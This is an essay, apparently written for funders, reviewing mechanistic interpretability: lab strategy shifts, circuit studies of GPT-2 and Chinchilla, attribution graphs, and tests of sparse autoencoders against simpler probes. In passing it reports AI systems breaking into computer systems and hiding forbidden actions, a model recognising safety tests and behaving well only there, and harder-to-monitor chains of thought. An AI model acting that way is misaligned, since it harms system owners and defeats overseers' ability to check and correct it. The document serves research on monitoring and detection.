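Nanda and colleagues are disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability research, including their own, and think near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. The errors in SAEs' reconstructions show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts partly compensate, which obscures what the disabled part did. Modern models also write long chains of thought and use outside tools, so an explanation would have to cover much more. The team no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, and acknowledges that it is technically giving up on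 complete reverse engineering.

Defenders of the field argue that it has already produced results. Researchers have found that language models sometimes plan ahead, and that they represent internally whether they know facts about a person or thing. When a Claude model began to recognise safety tests and behave well in them, researchers at Anthropic steered against that recognition to get a more accurate result. None of this work required anything close to a complete understanding of the models.

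The team does not want ambitious research to stop. They call it one bet among several and argue only that the next researcher would probably do more good on a pragmatic project. Members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, and they find it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research programmes, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The estimates are rough, and at least one researcher is listed under both approaches, but they fit the team's impression that pragmatic work was the more neglected.

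### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change during 2026, moving from its long-term programme of full reverse engineering towards work that should produce useful results within 18 months. Lindsey's explanation puts less weight on disappointment than that of DeepMind's team, and more on the immediate need for interpretability among people who work on safety at Anthropic.

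Developers need monitors that read a model's activations partly because black-box monitoring, such as reading a chain of thought, may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the more its developers need to read its activations. Segerie, a critic of the field, wanted to fund ways to keep models reasoning in plain English instead, but these results suggest that doing so is becoming harder.

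Investigations of AI incidents also create demand for interpretability. Claude and other AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Afterwards, a developer has to work out what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act as it did, then explain this to the public. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, so that developers can prevent some incidents.

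To meet these needs, Anthropic's team is tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes and developing ways to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, but this research now describes models at several levels of abstraction and doesn't always start from the smallest components.

One of the newer tools works very differently from circuit tracing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Leaving out important information should make the rebuilt activation less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions,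 but it doesn't require them to be readable or true. The descriptions did become more informative by the team's measures, and Anthropic used them to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Users get a plausible sentence about what the model is representing, which they then have to confirm by other means.

The two laboratories still differ in how they value SAEs and use proxy tasks. DeepMind's team made SAEs a low priority, whereas Anthropic still described them as a valuable tool in June 2026. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research.

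One project that Lindsey supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The group tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction in which the activations varied seemed to track how far the model was playing the Assistant. The group thought of a practical test only after noticing this. It could check whether holding the model at the Assistant end made it harder to trick into breaking its rules. If the group had insisted on a proxy task from the beginning, the project might have failed. Nanda and colleagues accept this, but they attribute the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusually good judgement and to early access to new models, which few other researchers have.

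### The case for full understanding

Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), considered this sort of judgment premature. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Gao's first argument compares understanding a model with debugging a program. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values, but each value gives only a little information, and the programmer may combine them into a completely wrong explanation. A debugger shows what the program is doing as it runs, and programmers who switch to one often find that several of their assumptions were false. Gao thinks a mechanistic understanding of a model would help in the same way, especially when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming.

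The second argument is that researchers who understood why a safety method worked would have a better idea of which changes to a model would break it. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models. A method that works for unknown reasons could stop working unpredictably, like a program that someone fixed by changing settings until it ran again.

A reader added a reason to expect pragmatic methods to reach a limit. Most of them give developers a warning signal. Once developers choose or train models to avoid triggering the signal, they also favour models that have learned to hide whatever triggers it. If researchers understood the cause of the bad behaviour, they could correct the cause instead. This is a real advantage, but only if ambitious research succeeds.

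### The evidence from sparse circuits

Gao's best evidence that it might succeed comes from small models. In 2022 researchers traced how a small version of GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the word "Mary". Although the task is simple, their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the feed-forward layers.

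Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most connections between parts are zero. Each part of such a model can affect only a few others, so there are fewer interactions to trace. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, they found circuits of about six channels and neurons, over 200 times fewer than in the GPT-2 circuit. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

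Gao's team also tested its circuits somewhat more strictly. To check that a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers hold everything outside it at its average value and see whether the model still behaves the same way. In the older work, those averages came from sentences like the ones under study, so they could still contain information about the task, such as the fact that the sentence contains two names. Gao's team took the averages from the whole range of the model's training text, which removes most of that information.

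The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the OpenAI team built its models to be easy to interpret, while the GPT-2 researchers had to work with an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to one small part of an ordinary model's behaviour. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next big target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. Gao hopes that studying it would reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to interpret.

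Nanda and colleagues are wary of this route. They leave very small language models, including GPT-2, off their list of promising places to explore because it is too easy to spend months on quirks that larger models don't share. They would still support such a project if it had a convincing North Star and proxy task.

The two sides also judge progress differently. DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious research, like all other research, by its results on practical tasks. Gao prefers to test the explanations themselves. For example, researchers can describe when each feature activates, use the descriptions to predict the activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the model gets much worse, the descriptions are missing something. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and hope to make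 them stricter over time.

A score of zero leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, as Gao points out, but it also shows how far the field is from full understanding. Tests like these are better than the reconstruction scores that misled DeepMind's team, because an explanation has to be fairly accurate to pass them. But they can't measure whether an accurate explanation is useful.

Another reader questioned whether the goal was coherent. They agreed with other critics that no person could hold a whole large model in mind, and added that even a perfect answer to a single question requires proof that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it. They also asked why the goal should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only to give more reliable answers than probes and prompts can. The reader still wanted the research to continue because it seemed especially likely to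 produce new kinds of tools and to carry over to different AI systems. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a large gamble that could bring great benefits.

### Do breakthroughs have a plan?

Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection to DeepMind's approach in a comment on the team's announcement. Ngo thought that theories of change, comparative advantage and a ten-year horizon steer people away from important science. Ngo argued that curiosity drives most major discoveries and that nobody can predict what they will be good for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before working it out. Potts makes a related comparison with fields that experts once dismissed, such as neural networks, which most AI researchers paid little attention to for long periods.

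History supports the claim that planners miss things, but it is a poor guide to what to fund, because people remember the dismissed fields that later succeeded and forget most of those that didn't. Curiosity also led Newton to spend many years on alchemy, without success. If nobody can foresee which curiosity-driven projects will matter, funders have a reason to support a variety of them, but no special reason to choose sparse circuits. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that some of the field should pursue it. They think it already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it.

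A reader replied to Ngo that curiosity was also the main force behind AI progress until recently, and so helped create the problem that safety researchers are trying to solve. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that researchers put this aside when they began scaling up deep learning to get better scores.

Ngo had also complained that much of AI safety had become "marginalist" and seemed to have given up on solving the problem. Rohin Shah, whom DeepMind's interpretability team credits with reaching many of its conclusions well before it did, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal improvements. He said that monitoring chains of thought, keeping untrusted models under control and interpreting reasoning models could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody knows in advance that they will be enough.

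Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" and distinguished engineering, which improves safety without a deep account of why it works, from science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, people will know before they have to rely on it. Ngo thinks engineering can reduce risk only if people get lucky, and that it can also do harm. Mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas of AI safety that Ngo considers robustly good, along with agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. However, Ngo also thought that too many beginners were choosing interpretability projects.

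Shah doubted that any area was as safe as that and would put at least a 10% chance on almost any of them making things worse, science included. What matters to him is whether the work reduces risk on average. He also found Ngo's views hard to combine, since Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. In a complicated situation, Shah argued, the chance of success tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. In its simplest form this is

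p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where p is the chance of success and x is the sum of everything that helps, minus everything that hinders. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. Raising x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a 50% chance of success, but only about 0.1 points to a 1% chance. So someone who thinks the outcome is in real doubt should expect ordinary improvements to help, and it is the deep pessimist who needs a breakthrough. There are exceptions. Perhaps the world is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, whatever engineers do, or perhaps nobody can tell which changes are improvements. Shah thought few people really held such views.

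Shah's argument is the better guide to spending most of the money, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the next Newton. But it doesn't settle how to divide money within interpretability, since ambitious research can also yield small improvements along the way. Ngo's distinction between engineering and science has a narrower use. It shows that a purely pragmatic field would lack a way to know that a method will work before someone has to trust it.

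### Can proxy tasks mislead?

People who aim for a score often find ways to raise it without achieving what it was supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set and still miss every strategic lie. They advise researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from the North Star and to replace the task when it does. When no good task exists yet, they think it is usually best to wait.

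This advice helps against a badly chosen test, but less against a gradual change of purpose. Ngo gave the example of research meant to stop models from acting differently when tested. Such research could become part of a method for making models safer, or it could end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. That evidence might be valuable, but a project could drift towards producing it while its scores kept improving.

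Another complaint about trying simple methods first is that it selects against understanding. If prompting or a probe solves the task, the researcher stops, and nobody learns why the model behaved as it did. A method that explains a little more but scores slightly lower is rejected, even if it would have proved useful in five years. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, because teams that try to do both end up prioritising the metric. The main example is the written descriptions of activations used at Anthropic. They don't reveal which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes them can describe thoughts that aren't there.

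Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people, and then try it. Members of the team claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone could check. The researcher with the most accurate explanation will do best at tasks like these.

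So the complaint depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. On that comparison alone, a developer would choose the classifiers. But Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous information, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A better text classifier would not have revealed that. Funders who reward only detection scores will get classifiers. They can avoid this by also setting tasks that require researchers to explain why a model did something, as both laboratories now do.

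### Were the critics right?

Dan Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He thanked Nanda for changing course in public, when most people do it quietly. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a list of research priorities in 2021 because he already doubted it, and he blamed its long dominance partly on the community's reverence for Chris Olah.

He can reasonably claim to have been right about the ambitious programme. Two of the laboratories best placed to make it work have shifted effort away from it, and DeepMind's team gives reasons much like his. He can also claim some credit for what replaced it. Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended representation engineering, and Anthropic used essentially that method when it took a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and used it to steer its model away from recognising tests. DeepMind's team cites this as an example of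 good work.

The changes do not support the stronger claim that studying models' internals has brought almost no returns, or Segerie's advice to leave the field for governance. Neither laboratory announced that it wanted less research on internals, and Lindsey reports a growing need for it. But interpretability researchers were always unlikely to conclude that their skills were useless, so their tools' performance is better evidence than their confidence.

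An AI company's priorities are an imperfect guide for a donor. A company has models to release and incidents to explain, so it has its own reasons to pay for monitors and investigations, but much less reason to pay for an interpretable copy of a model from 2018. Nanda and colleagues say that Google gives them a lot of freedom and that their advice applies equally to outsiders, who can use simple methods without much computing power. But their advice was about where one additional researcher should work, at a time when perhaps three times as many people worked on reverse engineering as on pragmatic projects. Anthropic has changed course since then. If others have followed, ambitious research may now be the more neglected kind, and there is less reason to move an additional researcher out of it than there was in 2025.

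## Is the work too narrow?

Critics who call mechanistic interpretability too narrow make at least three complaints: that researchers study small tasks in small models, that their explanations hold only for the inputs they tested, and that the field defines itself too narrowly to include other useful work. More money could help with the first problem by letting researchers study larger tasks and models. It would help much less if the explanations fail on new inputs, because the field would then produce more explanations with the same flaw.

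### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the best-known circuit in a language model, the one that Gao's team compared with its sparse circuits. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The circuit lets it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A person could do this in three steps: list the names (Mary, John, John), drop any name that appears twice, and give the one that is left. Wang's team found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

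An attention head gives each earlier word a weight and copies information from the words with the most weight. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those words. The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

| Group | Where the heads act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before |
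| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the cost of mistakes |
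| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Take over if researchers disable the name movers |

Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. They patched in one head's activations from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change travel along only one path, such as the direct path from that head to the output. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, the path mattered. Three name movers stood out, and the team then looked for the heads that influenced them, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

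To test the finished circuit, they measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56 for the whole model, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. They then replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with average values and left the feed-forward layers alone. The model kept 87% of the difference.

A circuit can match a model's score and still be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A researcher who finds one will match the model's performance but miss half of the mechanism. The mistake becomes obvious when the researcher disables the known circuit and the model carries on working. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from their circuit C and from the whole model M, and calculated

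|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average score difference between the two names. This gap was small when they removed heads at random or removed a whole group. When they searched for the worst possible set, it reached 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name. So the circuit and the model can behave very differently once certain heads are missing. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had matched the model's overall score even more closely, although it was easier to prove incomplete.

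The team also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead had no such effect. This was a prediction about new inputs, but Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and they couldn't fully explain what the model did with them.

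The team left much of the mechanism unexplained, even for ordinary sentences. They didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They left the feed-forward layers for later work, although the model couldn't do the task at all when they disabled every one after the first. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the important heads attended to neither name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

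All this effort went into one grammatical pattern in a small model from 2019, and researchers have been slow to move on. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still calls the study the standard for tracing a circuit by hand. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again used GPT-2 small and the same task, partly because its findings could be compared with earlier research.

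Wang and colleagues defend narrow studies by comparing them to biologists' work on model organisms, such as fruit flies, which often applies to other species. The backup heads support this comparison. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Google DeepMind's team later listed this kind of compensation among the obstacles to full reverse engineering.

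### Do the explanations hold for new inputs?

Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that researchers often say a neuron or circuit has a single role, and others then find exceptions. One of their examples is a neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the sentences researchers used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took more than 600,000 sentences from four collections and read the ten from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

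The team checked how common this was by having two people look for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. But a typical neuron showed two or three different patterns across the four collections. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

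The geometry of BERT's activations explains much of this. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so usually have something in common. A reader will see a pattern in them even if the direction has no general meaning.

This is a good reason to distrust labels based on one source of text, but it does not refute work like the GPT-2 study, which changed activations and measured the effect. Causal experiments also depend on the choice of inputs, however. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a task where a model must complete a range of years with a later year. Researchers patch in activations from a contrasting prompt, and the circuit they find can change substantially depending on whether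 the year in that prompt ends in "01" or "00".

Averaging can also hide differences in how a model handles a task. Most automatic methods score how much each connection matters on every example, average the scores and return one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes, without testing it, that the model uses a single mechanism for the task. A connection that scores 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest averages 0.5, the same as one that scores 0.5 on every example. If the model uses a different mechanism for each half, the resulting circuit will mix the two and may not describe either.

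*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) is the best test of whether circuit analysis works on a much larger model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. To learn how it answers multiple-choice questions, they looked only at how it gets from the right answer to that answer's letter. This step is harder than it sounds. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about as well as guessing, while the full model scored 68%.

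The existing techniques worked at this size. The team identified 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers) that together recovered most of the model's performance on six school and university subjects. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it. The team suspected that these heads represent an answer's place in the list, such as "second item". It could keep only three dimensions of the activations that determine where these heads attend, without making the heads any less effective.

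They then changed the format of the questions. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of prediction error. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

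Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this as evidence that the explanation was only partial, and Lieberum and colleagues agree. The result with random letters supports that conclusion well, but the result with numbers is weaker evidence because Chinchilla itself did badly on numbered questions, so there was little successful behaviour to explain.

The study was also a "many month manual slog", as Nanda put it in a post with the same title, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* It left him slightly more optimistic about studying small models, because he guessed that mechanisms are messy at every size and experiments on small models are much faster. This is a sensible defence of working on GPT-2, but it means accepting that the explanations will often be partial. For safety, that matters more than model size, because a partial explanation may not cover the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and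 Hiscott.

### Tracing many behaviours in one model

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method they could apply to a much wider range of behaviours. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one word of the model's output.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to an SAE, but it imitates what the feed-forward layers compute instead of rewriting activations at a single point. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the transcoder's imitation of the feed-forward output at layer n is

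ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

where the matrix Wₖₙ sets how much each feature at layer k adds to the output at layer n. Training rewards accurate imitation and, as with an SAE, penalises having many features active at once.

The researchers then replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, although the replacement may still reach it in a different way.

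Fixing the attention makes the direct effects between features easy to calculate. Each effect is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. A short prompt can still produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the least important parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. People then group related features by hand and test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

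In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the model's "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

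Other graphs showed how the model plans a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model started the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined. They also traced how the model adds numbers, works in several languages, judges whether it knows about a named person, refuses harmful requests, and works backwards from a desired answer while appearing to reason towards it.

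This range answers much of the complaint about small tasks and small models. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. All the published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is the team's own judgement, and another team with different prompts might reach a different figure.

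Because the method fixes attention, the graphs also can't show why a head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", only that it copied "Mary". The GPT-2 study had explained that choice, which is the main function of the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed into them in GPT-2 small. The newer method covers far more behaviours, but it would miss this central step in the field's best-known circuit.

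It is much faster, though. Once the transcoder exists, an experienced researcher can usually understand the main steps in a successful graph within one or two hours, although testing them takes longer. In 2026, researchers began to automate the parts that still needed people. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that play similar roles, then uses one language model to describe each group and a second to score the descriptions. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single system to remove unnecessary connections from a network until only the circuit for a behaviour remained. The system found circuits for twelve behaviours and then for others it had not been trained on.

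In the widest-ranging of these projects, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model used descriptions of the features in each graph to group them. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. It then labeled graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and another language model picked out those that seemed worth a person's time.

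A success rate of 97% is impressive, but the researchers already knew what the intermediate step should be. Nobody knew what the Wikipedia graphs should contain, so the larger experiment shows that labelling a thousand graphs is now practical, not that the labels are right. Automation can let researchers examine many more behaviours, but it can't recover what the graphs leave out, such as why the model attends to particular tokens.

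### Who decides what counts as mechanistic?

The complaint that the field shuts out useful work is partly about the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people use it for four different things:

- research that identifies the causal steps inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community
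- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image networks from saliency maps. When the field turned to language models a year later, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been working on the same subject since at least 2016. They were already training probes, looking for the roles of individual neurons, and sometimes changing activations to test their findings. Many newcomers joined from outside NLP because they were worried about existential risk. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so the two groups often missed each other's results.

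As a result, people solved the same problems twice. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The boundary was also hard to apply consistently. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. That paper described the experiment that made a model locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers had already used patching on neural networks two years earlier.

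Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with a stricter definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts one by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, under which an explanation must:

- concern the network itself and not the wider system around it
- refer to real things inside the network
- trace a continuous chain of causes
- make predictions that could turn out to be false

This is a good standard for a scientific explanation but a poor guide to funding. A probe that finds only a correlation would fail it, even if the probe reliably caught harmful requests. An account of how a model misbehaves over many steps because of the tools it is using would also fail.

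Some sceptics call interpretability "merely analysis", meaning that it can describe models but not improve them. Potts replies that the best techniques can do both, and that anyone who excludes the improvements from interpretability defines the field too narrowly. One of Potts's examples is how transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the weaknesses of the original scheme and found better ones, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

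Potts is right that critics can't prove the work useless by defining the field so that its useful results don't count. But Potts describes the research on word order as interpretability "in a broad sense", and a broad definition can make the field's record look better than it is, because almost any careful study of a model could count. A success of that kind gives a donor little reason to expect good results from the next circuit-tracing project.

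The label has also become less informative because it attracts money and students. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that many NLP researchers now use the term for work they were already doing. They welcome the attention the newcomers have brought, and the two groups have started to merge. For example, Saphra has since worked with Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) on *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field's value for AI safety. Barez had helped organise a major mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024. A simple way for funders to encourage this merging would be to ask applicants to compare their methods with earlier NLP work, whatever they call their own.

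## Does it beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Some of the strongest evidence against mechanistic interpretability comes from tasks with measurable results. Researchers have compared its more elaborate methods with simpler ones on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, changing what a model writes about and removing dangerous knowledge from it. The simpler methods have usually performed better. This objection matters even if full understanding of models is possible, because a developer who can get the same benefit from a much simpler tool has little reason to wait for that understanding.

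Most of the tests are of SAEs, partly because many researchers had worked on them and partly because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the ones an SAE finds. Success at a practical task is one of the few other ways to tell whether an SAE has found anything that matters.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something possible that was difficult without them.

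The training data combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules) to some harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

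The team expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should rely on the relevant ones, such as features for danger or violence.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better. The team scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Apollo Research also found that ordinary probes did better when it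 tried to detect deception in a similar way.

The problem was partly that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, scores fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The lost information therefore mattered more on unfamiliar data, where a safety monitor most needs to be reliable.

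The team points out that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. One of the SAE features that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting them. The team removed differences like this before training the final probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have relied on question marks too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

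### A test on 113 tasks

Results from one task may not hold for others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They looked for conditions that might favour SAEs: very few training examples, far more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

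Researchers tested whether SAEs would help somebody who already had the standard tools. For each task, they selected the best of five ordinary methods on one set of data and scored it on another. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly, so choosing it was often a mistake. With scarce or uneven data, adding SAEs made no meaningful difference. This procedure doesn't work if the labels are wrong or the test data is unfamiliar, because the first set of data is then a poor guide to the second. Under those conditions, the researchers instead compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the ordinary probe did better on average.

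In one easily traced failure, a feature that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on a task related to misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to a weak baseline. In their own tests, SAE probes that used only the last token of each prompt beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. When they let the SAE probes use the whole prompt, as Anthropic had, the figure rose to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt, it fell to 8.7%.

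Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks these experiments are a weak test of SAEs, because even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. He thinks they instead tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Both teams partly agree. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and Smith's team became less sure that an ideal SAE should do better. But a member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if a probe can do this and they can't.

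The reply is right for a developer choosing a monitor, but Marks has the better argument on whether SAEs find real structure. A model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. A probe will find the human concept because it is trained to match their labels, while an SAE might find the model's. One reader of the DeepMind results therefore suggested a fairer test: using SAE features to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

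### Steering towards a topic

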